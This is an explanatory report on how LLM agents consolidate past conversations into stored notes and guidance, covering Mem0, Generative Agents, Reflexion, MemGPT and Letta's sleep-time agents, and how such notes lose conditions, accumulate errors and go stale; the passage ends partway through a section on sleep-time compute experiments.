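# Background memory consolidation in LLM agents: how a second model rewrites past conversations into stored guidance, and how that guidance goes wrong

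## What background memory consolidation is

Background memory consolidation gives an AI agent a memory that lasts from one session to the next. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop, so that it can call tools, receive the results and continue a task over many steps. To consolidate memory, an LLM reads records of past conversations together with any existing notes, and writes a shorter, more general set of notes. The software around the agent then gives it some of those notes the next time it works. The work is called "background" because it happens between the user's requests or alongside them, rather than as part of writing a reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it in their products and call it "dreaming".

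### Why the memory has to be written down

An LLM stores what it learns in training as numbers called weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. Anything else the model takes into account must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. When the session ends, that text is lost unless a program has saved it. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant et al., 2025), a paper on a memory system of the same name, gives the example of a user who mentions that she is vegetarian and avoids dairy. When she asks for dinner ideas on another day, the assistant suggests chicken.

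An alternative to stored notes is to paste all the old conversations back in. Chhikara and colleagues tried this on LOCOMO, a set of ten long conversations of about 26,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model given the whole conversation answered about 73% of the questions correctly, as judged by another LLM, while a model working from Mem0's notes answered about 67% correctly. But the slowest 5% of answers took at least 17 seconds with the full conversation, compared with at least 1.4 seconds with the notes, because the model had to reread everything for each question. A working relationship of several months also outgrows any context window, and the one remark that matters is buried under hours of unrelated programming. The case for notes therefore rests mostly on speed and scale, and condensing a record that still fits in the window can reduce accuracy.

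### The loop

A program first logs each conversation or task attempt word for word, and this raw record is called an episode. Later, the consolidator, the model that does the rewriting, receives the new episodes and the current notes. It writes a new version of the memory store, the text that the program keeps outside the model between sessions. The store contains facts about the user or past events, as well as stored guidance, which is notes on how the agent should act. When the next request comes in, the program either loads the whole store into the context window or searches it for notes that seem relevant. The agent acts on the request and the notes, and the log of what it does becomes the next episode.

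In symbols:

M(t+1) = C(M(t), E(t))

a = π(x, R(M(t), x))

Here t counts the rounds of consolidation, M(t) is the memory store during round t, E(t) is the set of episodes logged in that round, and C is the consolidator. In the second line, x is the agent's current input, R is the retrieval step that picks notes from the store, π is the policy by which the agent turns text into behaviour, and a is the resulting action or reply. If the program preloads everything, R(M(t), x) is M(t). The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scheme but splits C into a step that forms candidate memories and a step that merges them into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what has little use.

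The two lines are coupled. E(t) consists of inputs, actions and their results, and the actions depend on M(t), so the consolidator reads evidence that its own earlier notes helped produce. Suppose a note wrongly states that a user wants very short answers. The agent then gives very short answers and the user puts up with them. The log now contains a dozen short answers and no complaint, which the consolidator could easily take as confirmation that the note is right.

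The "second model" that maintains the notes may be a separate model or the same model under another prompt. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied both arrangements. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a first set of notes, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept updating them, and three Qwen models of different sizes tried to solve tasks using the updated notes. In other experiments, a single model kept its own notes, so no other model reviewed the lessons it wrote.

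The consolidator need not be elaborate software. The one in *H-Mem* (2026) works from a page of instructions. The prompt tells the model not to invent facts or generalise beyond the evidence, and to preserve names, numbers, dates and constraints. Each merged memory must draw on at least two distinct sources. Where sources conflict, the model must record the conflict rather than pick a side, and it may leave many items unmerged. These rules are sensible, and they read like a list of what goes wrong, but the model may fail to follow them.

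The word "consolidation" comes from research on the brain. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued in 1995 that brains use a fast system to record single experiences and a slow one to gradually work them into general knowledge, so that new events do not overwrite old learning. Zhang and colleagues apply this scheme to agents, with the log as the fast store and the notes as the slow one. They point out that a design that discards each episode after rewriting it no longer has both stores the analogy depends on.

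### Three things it is easily confused with

Fine-tuning also carries experience forward, but it changes the model's weights through further training, while consolidation changes only text. A person can therefore open the notes, read them, and correct or delete a line. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *HaluMem* that nobody can look up, update or remove knowledge in the weights this directly, and that outdated facts a model learned in training are often hard to replace.

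Compaction summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. When the context window is nearly full, the program replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Consolidation uses much the same technique, an LLM shortening text, and Hu and colleagues concede that the distinction disappears in practice for an agent's short-term memory. But a compaction summary serves the current task and can be discarded with it, while a consolidated note has to make sense weeks later, in a task nobody had in mind when the consolidator wrote it.

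The third neighbour is the note saved during a conversation, and here the Mem0 system of 2025 is the clearest example. It processed each new pair of messages in two phases. In the first, an LLM (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) received the new pair, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the whole conversation, and extracted facts that seemed worth keeping. In the second, the system looked up the ten most similar notes in the store for each candidate fact and asked the LLM to choose one of four operations:

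- ADD creates a new note, when nothing equivalent exists.
- UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing note. In the published pseudocode the new text replaces the old, provided that it contains more information.
- DELETE removes a note that the new fact contradicts. (The pseudocode for this branch removes the old note and does not itself store the new fact.)
- NOOP, for "no operation", leaves the store as it is.

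Each of these decisions concerns one fact and a handful of similar notes. No step identifies what twenty conversations have in common, as a background consolidator is meant to do. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because UPDATE rewrites notes and Mem0 already refreshed its running summary in a separate background process.

Mem0's own product also no longer uses the four operations. The company announced in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that it had dropped UPDATE and DELETE and now only adds, because overwriting sometimes erased key information from the original fact and deletions sometimes removed things that mattered later.

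### What the designer has to choose

The first choice is what the consolidator reads. It can read only the new episodes, the new episodes and the existing notes, or the whole archive of raw logs. Reading the existing notes lets it avoid duplicates and correct itself, but also makes every earlier mistake in them part of its input. The way episodes are grouped matters too. Zhang and colleagues got better notes when the consolidator processed each type of task separately than when it processed different types together.

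Designers must also decide whether to store what the assistant says. Mem0's older version often ignored the assistant's statements, so one like "I've booked your flight for March 3" might not be stored. The new version gives them the same weight as the user's, and Mem0 reports that its score for recalling them on one benchmark rose from 46 to 98. But this risks storing the assistant's mistakes. Chen and colleagues planted false assistant remarks, which the user never confirmed, in their test conversations. In the shorter of their two datasets, Mem0's older version kept only 57% of these remarks out of memory. Mem0 has published no comparable figure for the new version, so it is not yet clear that the change is an improvement in every respect.

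Systems also differ in when they consolidate. Hu and colleagues describe some that update memory at the end of each task and others that do so continuously. A nightly or weekly schedule is also possible. Consolidating less often means fewer rewrites, but the notes stay out of date for longer. When Chhikara and colleagues tested Zep, a competing product, searches for newly added memories often failed but worked several hours later. They attributed the delay to extensive background processing. Their explanation deserves some caution because they are competitors, but any system that defers consolidation will have a delay of this kind.

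The last choice, and probably the most consequential, is whether to keep old notes. In-place rewriting replaces the old wording, which is lost. *MoM* (2026) raises the standard objection that once a system has overwritten a note, it cannot recover from a wrong decision by consulting its memory, because the evidence is gone. An append-only memory avoids this by adding new notes without editing old ones.

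Keeping old memories instead of overwriting them makes retrieval harder. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, developers should expect the number of stored memories to keep growing, and the search step is responsible for ranking current facts above outdated ones. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in the store. Mem0's own figures suggest that handling such conflicts is not easy. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of a million tokens, the new system scored 64 overall and 36 on resolving contradictions, its lowest result in any category. Mem0 also measured the headline gains in its announcement (from 71 to 92.5 on LOCOMO) itself, and the same release changed the retrieval method and the treatment of the assistant's statements, so it is unclear how much the end of overwriting contributed to those gains.

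A system can also retire notes without deleting them. The graph version of Mem0 in the 2025 paper marked an outdated relation as invalid but kept it. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes an offline "dreaming" step that archives the superseded note, links it to its replacement, and keeps a reference to the source records behind the change. In its worked example, one stored note credits the Japanese artist Nobuhiro Watsuki with *Rurouni Kenshin*, and a newer one credits him with *The Fairly OddParents*. The consolidator archives the first and keeps the second. This is correct under the benchmark's rules, since the test deliberately uses made-up facts and the newer statement is supposed to replace the older one. But Watsuki did create *Rurouni Kenshin*, so the step archived a true statement and kept a false one. Someone can still restore the true statement because it remains in the archive.

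### How a note goes wrong

This report refers throughout to four basic kinds of error. Omission means something worth keeping never reaches the notes or is later lost from them. Corruption means a note survives but its meaning changes. Invention means the notes contain something no episode supports. Staleness means a note was once right but the facts have since changed. Other researchers classify these errors slightly differently, but the problems they describe are essentially the same. Chen and colleagues use the categories fabrication, errors, conflicts and omissions. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated, fabricated and conflated memories, along with summaries that are too general or leave out crucial details.

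*HaluMem* has examples of most of these. In one, a user explains that a new fascination with parrots has made him reconsider his old dislike of them, and the system stores "dislikes parrots". This is corruption, though it could also be called staleness because he did once dislike them. In another, the assistant wrongly gives a friend's name as Mark, and the system stores that name even though the user goes on to call the friend Joseph. In a third, the user reports that her health has worsened to "poor", but the stored entry is still "good".

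Chen and colleagues also tested six memory systems on simulated conversations that spanned years of a fictional person's life, using GPT-4o to judge the store after each session. On the shorter dataset, five of the six missed more than half of the changes they should have recorded. Mem0, in its 2025 form, got 25.5% of the updates right, missed 74%, and made a wrong update in less than 1% of cases. Most failures began earlier, at extraction. If a system had never stored the original fact, it had nothing to update, so few cases got far enough for a wrong update to occur. The low rate of wrong updates therefore doesn't show that Mem0 rarely invents memories. In every system whose store the researchers could inspect, fewer than 62% of the extracted memories were accurate.

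Omitting a detail can also corrupt a note, because if the detail was a condition, what remains means something else. This can happen without any single step looking like a mistake, as in this invented example. A woman who runs a small import business tells her assistant to leave the payment tables out of contract summaries for the Monday call with the Lisbon office, because Lisbon has the spreadsheet open, and to keep them in for everybody else. Three rounds of consolidation follow.

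| Rewrite | Text of the note |
|---|---|
| First | For the Monday Lisbon call, leave payment tables out of contract summaries (Lisbon has the spreadsheet). |
| Second | Likes short contract summaries without payment tables, e.g. for the Lisbon call. |
| Third | Does not want payment tables in summaries. |

The first version drops the half-sentence about everybody else and is still usable. In the second, the consolidator merges the note with another about her preference for brevity and turns the condition into an example. Examples are the first thing cut when text has to be shorter, and the third version drops this one. A week later she asks for a summary for her accountant and gets one without any payment dates. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before it would probably have approved all three, because the fault is obvious only in comparison with the original message.

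In a simulated household, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent's notes from one kind of chore lost the conditions under which they applied. The notes then misled the agent on a similar chore with an extra step, cleaning the object before putting it away.

### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

If each rewrite keeps any given detail with probability 0.95, independently of other details and earlier rewrites, the chance that a detail survives n rewrites is 0.95^n. This rate is generous, and a reader comparing one version with the next would hardly notice the loss. Yet about 77% of the original details remain after five rewrites, 60% after ten, and 36% after twenty. A single pass over the raw logs at the same late date, with the same error rate, would keep 95%.

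In practice, new sessions keep adding material, and the latest session has been through only one rewrite. If twenty sessions contribute equally and the consolidator rewrites the store after each, about 61% of all details survive on average, with the losses concentrated in the oldest sessions.

False statements that the consolidator invents accumulate by the same rule. Suppose a store starts with 100 true details and each rewrite adds one false statement. Each later rewrite keeps a false statement with the same probability as a true one, 0.95, because a consolidator given only the notes can't tell them apart. After 20 rewrites, the store holds about 36 of the original details and 13 false statements.

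This calculation doesn't describe a particular system. Real losses are not independent, because a fact that comes up in every session can be recorded again each time, while nothing restores a lost condition that the user mentioned only once. Redoing the whole archive after each of twenty sessions also means reading 210 sessions' worth of logs (1 + 2 + … + 20), compared with 20 for the incremental method, and at some point the archive no longer fits in the context window. A model that has to condense twenty sessions at once may also keep less than 95% of what is in them. Still, the calculation is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues observed. One pass over a fixed pool of records produced more useful notes than batch-by-batch updates from the same records, and continued updating could leave an agent worse off than having no notes. A fresh pass is possible only if the logs have been kept,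 which is easy to overlook when storage is tight.

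## Reflection in Generative Agents and Reflexion, 2023

Background consolidation in LLM agents originates in two papers from the spring of 2023. In *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), a model reread the experiences of simulated characters and wrote general conclusions about them. In *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023), a model reread a failed attempt at a task and wrote a lesson for the next attempt. Both papers called this step reflection. Today's products run the same central step between a user's requests, which neither paper did. A Reflexion agent retries the task and may find out that its lesson was wrong, whereas the characters in *Generative Agents* had no such test.

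### The memory stream and the retrieval score

Park and colleagues built Smallville, a game town with 25 characters, all played by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The program recorded what each character did and perceived in a list called the memory stream. Each entry was a short sentence, such as "The refrigerator is empty", stored with the times it was created and last retrieved.

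The full memory stream did not fit in the context window, and a summary of it worked poorly. The researchers asked Isabella Rodriguez, an agent who works in the town's café, what she was passionate about. Using a summary of all her experiences, she talked about collaborations, cleanliness and organisation. When the program retrieved selected records instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

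To select records, the program gave each one a score with three parts:

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the record.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it when the program creates the record, with brushing teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10.
- Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The model converts both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings), and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between them.

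The program then rescaled each part across all records, so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1, and added them up with equal weights:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Isabella is planning the party and has only three records in her stream. The rescaled values are in brackets.

| Record | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
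|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria offered to help decorate the café | 10 | 0.951 (0.89) | 5 (0.50) | 0.80 (1.00) | 2.39 |
| The landlord raised the café's rent | 100 | 0.606 (0.00) | 8 (1.00) | 0.60 (0.20) | 1.20 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 (1.00) | 2 (0.00) | 0.55 (0.00) | 1.00 |

For the first record, raw recency is 0.995^10 = 0.951. The raw values range from 0.606 to 0.995, so the rescaled value is (0.951 − 0.606) / (0.995 − 0.606) = 0.89. Its importance becomes (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.50, and its relevance becomes 1 because it is the highest of the three records. The program passes the top-ranked records to the model until the context window is full.

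Rescaling the recency scores to run from 0 to 1 makes age matter more than it would under the decay rate alone. With a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, recency takes almost six days to halve, and the main simulation lasted two days. But after rescaling, the stalest record scores 0 and the freshest scores 1, however small the gap between them. Recency is also measured from the last retrieval, so a record that comes up often keeps a high recency score, whether or not it is true.

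### From records to conclusions

Agents with only raw records gave shallow answers. When the simulated student Klaus Mueller was asked which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he only ever met in passing, because Wolfgang appeared in his records most often. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Reflection began when the importance scores of a character's latest events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The program gave the model the 100 most recent records and prompted it for the three most salient high-level questions it could answer from them, such as what topic Klaus was passionate about. The program then used each question as a search query, gave the model the relevant records as a numbered list, and prompted it for five insights, each with the numbers of the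 records that supported it. One insight was that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The program added this sentence to the memory stream, with pointers to the four records.

The memory was append-only, so anyone who doubted an insight could follow its pointers back to the observations. But the pointers only identified the records the model had cited, and the program never checked whether those records supported the insight.

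### What the raters preferred

To test whether reflection helped, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two game days and asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability. The answers came from the full system, three versions without access to some kinds of memory, and crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the character's life. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method for rating video game players.

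| Condition | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without any access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two conditions. Under TrueSkill's default settings, a three-point gap means the full system would beat the version without reflection in roughly 70% of direct comparisons. The benefit is clearest in questions that require combining several experiences. Despite many conversations with Wolfgang, Maria did not know what to give him for his birthday without reflection, but with it she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

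The experiment supports a narrower claim than "reflection improves memory". Raters judged believability, and a confident answer can be believable without being correct. The researchers also designed one of the five question categories to require reflection. They removed the reflections only for the interviews, so every version of a character drew on memories from a simulation in which it had reflections. They argue that this probably understates the benefit. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether a bad reflection had already misled a character.

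The characters in Generative Agents made several kinds of memory error. Rajiv had heard that Sam was running in the local election but said he hadn't followed it much. Tom knew what he planned to discuss with Isabella at the Valentine's Day party but was not sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved one memory and missed the other. Complete fabrication was rare, occurring in six of 453 answers about whether one character knew another.

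Embellishment was more of a problem. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that evidently came from the model's training data about the 18th-century economist. Each added a false detail to a true memory, which is harder to notice than a wholly false memory. Because characters record what others tell them, an embellishment could also enter another character's memory stream as an ordinary observation.

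Isabella's interests also changed over the two days. Other characters suggested ideas for her party that did not fit her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. She later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to be helpful made the characters too cooperative.

### Reflexion's lessons from failure

Reflexion is a method for agents that can retry a task after failing it. It has three components. The actor is an LLM that attempts the task. The evaluator, which can be another LLM or a simple rule, scores the attempt, often as pass or fail. After a failure, the self-reflection model receives the log of the attempt, the score and the lessons from earlier attempts, and writes a short lesson on what went wrong and what to do differently. The program places this lesson in the actor's context for the next attempt.

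The buffer usually holds one to three lessons, and once it is full, each new lesson replaces the oldest. Shinn and colleagues kept it short to fit in the context window. Context windows have since grown, and later systems let advice accumulate into long playbooks, but the original design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent with a buffer of three.

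One of Reflexion's tests was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where there was also a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. Noting the lamp's location helped, but the advice about the order made no difference, because the agent took the mug first again. The location was useful only because the room was the same each time, so the lesson applied to that room and not to mugs and lamps in general.

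Over 12 rounds of retries, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflecting. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% on its own and 91.0% with Reflexion. A weaker open model, starchat-beta, scored 26% with or without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not useful.

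### Where the success signal comes from

Reflexion can only write a useful lesson if it receives a signal that something went wrong. Shinn and colleagues used a different signal for each type of task.

| Task | Source of the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A rule that detects repeated actions and attempts of more than 30 actions, or an LLM's judgement | 130 of 134 solved with the rule |
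| HotPotQA (questions about Wikipedia articles) | Comparison with the correct answer | From 39% to 51% (GPT-4 with search) |
| HumanEval | Tests the model writes itself and the computer runs | From 80.1% to 91.0% |
| MBPP (another set of Python problems) | Tests the model writes itself and the computer runs | From 80.1% to 77.1% |

The last two rows show results from the same method, and the quality of the tests explains much of the difference. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. Because passing the tests ended the loop, the agent submitted these faulty programs with no further reflection.

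Shinn and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding both tests and written reflection raised this to 68%, while adding only tests left it at 60%. Adding only reflection lowered it to 52%, because the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. The gain and the drop are each only four problems, so their exact sizes mean little, but the drop is consistent with a larger study published later that year.

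In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In one version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model itself decided whether to change its answer.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With correct answers as a guide | After two reviews without them |
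|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

The scores in the middle column could hardly have gone down, because the program stopped once an answer was right and the model never had a chance to change it to a wrong one. Even random guesses at the remaining questions would have raised the score. Huang and colleagues therefore criticised Reflexion for using correct answers as a signal. This criticism applies to Reflexion's results on HotPotQA, where Huang and colleagues used the same 100 questions. The agent never saw the correct answer, as Shinn and colleagues had stressed, but it did learn whether its own answer was wrong. The criticism doesn't apply to HumanEval, where the model wrote its own tests, and Huang and colleagues recommend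 running code as a source of outside feedback.

Their title is too strong for the models of 2026. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that five newer models improved without outside feedback, most clearly on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. A second look removed about 66% of the errors on these puzzles on average. The gains were smaller on questions that are harder to check and for the strongest model, which had less room to improve.

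Whether a second look helps also depends on how much was right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as:

change = (1 − A) × r − A × h

Here A is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it had started at only 17%. On a reading test, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell about a point because it had started at 89%.

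Applied to memory, the formula suggests that the better a set of notes is, the more damage a careless revision can do. This is an extrapolation, since neither study tested notes, but it fits the finding in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that continued updating could leave an agent worse off than having no notes. A consolidator that reads ordinary conversations also has a weaker signal than Reflexion had, because conversations rarely come with a test result.

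### Reflections built on reflections

Park and colleagues' program deliberately included old reflections among the records it gathered for a new one. This let the model build a tree, with observations at the bottom and more abstract conclusions higher up, such as the idea that Klaus is highly dedicated to his research. But the numbered list the model received did not mark which statements were observations and which were its own earlier conclusions.

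In an invented example of the risk, Klaus walks past Maria without greeting her, and the program records it in her stream. The model first concludes that Klaus is annoyed with her, then cites that reflection to conclude that he is pulling away from their friendship. At the next round, the model receives all three statements, which look like three pieces of evidence although they rest on one event. If the missed greeting doubles the odds that Klaus is annoyed, even odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Counting it three times gives 8 to 1, or 89%. Maria might then plan her day to avoid him, and her stream would fill with real observations of days when they did not speak.

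The same thing can happen to an agent doing practical work. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain software call always fails. The agent stops making the call, so it never gets the successful result that would correct the mistake.

Reflexion offers some protection against bad lessons, since retries test them and the small buffer should soon drop them. But the self-reflection model also reads the earlier lessons and can copy them, so a copy can remain after the original leaves the buffer. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined public Reflexion logs from ALFWorld, produced with gpt-3.5-turbo. In 16 of the 50 tasks that led to at least one reflection, half or more of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones.

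Dixit and colleagues then reran those 16 tasks, erasing the memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory now took one each, so the stored lessons had probably been hindering the agent. The agent failed the other 14 even without memory. They also report that none of the 121 reflections on these tasks named the right object. For a task that required putting a cooled mug in a coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The count of zero correct reflections is less certain, because they inferred the right object from the names of the game's folders, and a mismatch between folders and logs would produce the same result.

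More specific feedback reduced the copying. When a program extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to the self-reflection model, the average share of near copies fell from 64% to 10%, although the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks.

An outside signal does not guarantee a correct lesson either. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a task whose rules forbid paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. An agent tries it anyway, and the payment is rejected. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and try again. It correctly notices that it failed, but its lesson recommends the same forbidden payment. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, systems of this type usually store a lesson on the agent's own judgement, without separately checking that it is true.

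Each conclusion could be checked by tracing it back to the original events. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes an audit that looks for support in the interaction history and does not count earlier memories written from that history as independent evidence for other claims drawn from it. In the example of Klaus and Maria, that would leave one missed greeting as the only evidence. The audit needs the original records, which Generative Agents keeps and links to its reflections. Reflexion's buffer stores only the lessons, so an audit would also need the logs of the attempts.

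## Letta's sleep-time agents

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with lasting memory, moved consolidation into the background in April 2025. A primary agent talks to the user while a second one, the sleep-time agent, rewrites the primary agent's notes. The accompanying paper reported that this greatly reduced the computation needed at answer time on mathematics problems. However, every test started from fresh material, so the paper doesn't show what happens to a memory when the same process rewrites it for months.

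### MemGPT's self-edited memory

The design replaced MemGPT, an earlier system by several of the same researchers (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). MemGPT was meant to work around the small context windows of the time. GPT-4 at its release could take in about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 140 chat messages. MemGPT uses a technique from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data to and from the disk. The context window is like the computer's memory, and databases outside it are like the disk.

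The context window has three parts. The first is a set of fixed instructions that describe the memory system. The second, the working context, is a size-limited block for key facts about the user and the character the agent plays. The third is a queue of recent messages, which starts with a summary of older messages that no longer fit. Outside the window, recall storage keeps every message word for word, and archival storage holds any other text the agent saves.

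The model edits the working context through function calls, which are commands in a fixed format that the program carries out. When the text fills about 70% of the window, the program inserts a warning so that the model can save important information. When the window is full, the program removes enough messages to free about half of it, and an LLM writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. Details from early messages are therefore summarized repeatedly, although the original messages remain in recall storage.

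To test this, Packer and colleagues asked questions about details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly on its own and 92.5% with MemGPT, as judged by another LLM. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 38.7% and 66.9%. The comparison favored MemGPT, which could search the full text of the sessions, while the models on their own had only a summary. GPT-4's context window could also have held all five sessions, which had about a dozen messages each, or roughly 3,000 tokens in total by the paper's estimate of message length. The result is good evidence for keeping the episodes, but it is little evidence about the quality of the notes.

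### Two agents and a shared memory

A MemGPT agent normally edited its memory during the conversation, although it could also run on a timer without a message from the user. Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), which announced the new design, gives three reasons for changing this. The agent could be slow because the user had to wait while it called its memory tools. Letta also thought that having one agent manage memory along with everything else could make it less reliable. Finally, memories could become messy over time because the agent added them bit by bit.

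The new primary agent can send messages, use the developer's tools, and search past conversations and archival memory. It has no tools for editing its core memory, the part that is always in its context window. Only the sleep-time agent can edit that memory, and it can also edit its own. The primary agent can read the current notes at any time, even while the sleep-time agent is still working on them.

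Letta suggests using a stronger model in the background than in the primary agent, since nobody is waiting for the background model. For example, GPT-4.1 can work behind a primary agent that runs on the faster GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues tested the reverse, having a small model keep updating notes that a larger one had written.

Letta's documentation page *Sleep-time agents* marks the feature as experimental. Core memory consists of memory blocks, which the page defines as labelled sections of the context window, each with a character limit. The sample code creates a "human" block for the user and a "persona" block for the agent. Several agents can share a block, so the primary agent sees whatever the sleep-time agent writes there. Once a block is full, the sleep-time agent has to shorten or remove something before it can add anything.

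Letta's *Base tools* lists four commands for editing blocks:

- `memory_insert` adds text at a chosen line.
- `memory_replace` exchanges one passage for another, or deletes it. The command fails if the old passage doesn't match exactly or occurs more than once.
- `memory_rethink` replaces the whole block. Letta recommends it for condensing clutter and for major reorganisation, and advises against using it to add a single line.
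- `memory_finish_edits` signals that the editing is complete.

The first two commands leave the rest of the block unchanged. With `memory_rethink`, the model rewrites the entire block, so any sentence it leaves out is lost.

By default, the sleep-time agent runs after every five steps the primary agent takes and receives the new messages each time. Despite its name, it doesn't wait for a quiet period. Letta advises intervals of about five or ten steps, because more frequent runs use many tokens and have diminishing returns. At the default setting, an agent that takes 100 steps in a day would trigger 20 runs. If each run rewrote the whole memory and kept 95% of the details, the rate used earlier, about 36% of the original details would remain after those 20 runs. The loss would be smaller if most runs made only local edits.

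### What the default instructions ask for

The sleep-time agent's instructions are stored in a memory block. *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, a thread on Letta's forum, reproduces the few lines of default text. They describe the agent as an expert in conversation memory that can make blocks more concise, identify patterns in the user's behaviour, and "make inferences based on the memory". Under these instructions, the blocks should contain everything important about the conversation.

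These instructions call for everything important in fewer words but leave the model to decide what is important. They also invite inferences about the user without telling the model to label them as such or record the evidence for them. The H-Mem prompt described earlier, by contrast, forbids generalising beyond the evidence. Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter on three evenings. A sleep-time agent might write that she is unhappy in her job, when she is actually helping her brother. That sentence would then be in the primary agent's context for every request, with nothing to distinguish it from something she had said.

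The complaint in the thread was that the default instructions often produce agents that are "kind of lazy". A proposed replacement would have the agent save information by default, infer preferences from behaviour and remove outdated information. This might reduce omissions, but it would also give the agent more chances to invent information. Another suggestion was to tell the agent it could revise its own instruction block as it learned what to save. The consolidator C would then change from round to round along with the memory M.

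### Preparing an answer before the question

The research paper treats the matter more abstractly. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, start from the usual arrangement, in which a model receives a question and its background material together:

T_B(q, c) → a

Here q is the question, c is the context (for example, a document or a code repository), a is the answer, and T_B is the model's reasoning with a computation budget of B. Researchers call computation at this stage test-time compute, and the user has to wait for it. But the context is often available long before the question, so the model can work on it in advance:

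S(c) → c′

T_b(q, c′) → a

The sleep-time step, S, rewrites the context c into c′, a version with useful conclusions already worked out. The model then answers from c′ with a compute budget b, which can be much smaller than the budget B for answering from c.

In one of the paper's problems, a juggler has 240 balls. A quarter are tennis balls and the rest are golf balls. A third of the tennis balls are black, and a fifth of those are marked. A third of the golf balls are cyan, and half of those are marked. Before any question arrives, the model can work out that there are 60 tennis balls and 180 golf balls, and that 4 of the tennis balls and 30 of the golf balls are marked. If the question is then how many balls are marked in total, the model only has to add 4 and 30.

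In the experiments, the model produced c′ with a command called `rethink_memory`, which replaced the current text with a new version. It could use the command up to ten times before the question arrived. Its general instructions were to draw all the logical conclusions and form all the hypotheses it could, and to prefer new information to existing memories. If it was uncertain, it was to consider the possibilities and then state the most likely new facts in place of the old ones. A guess could therefore replace an earlier fact in the notes without being marked as a guess.

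### Savings on mathematics problems

To test the method, Lin and colleagues split existing mathematics problems into a context and a question. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on Stateful GSM-Symbolic, which contains 7,500 school-level problems. They tested four models trained to reason at length on Stateful AIME, which contains 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American mathematics competition.

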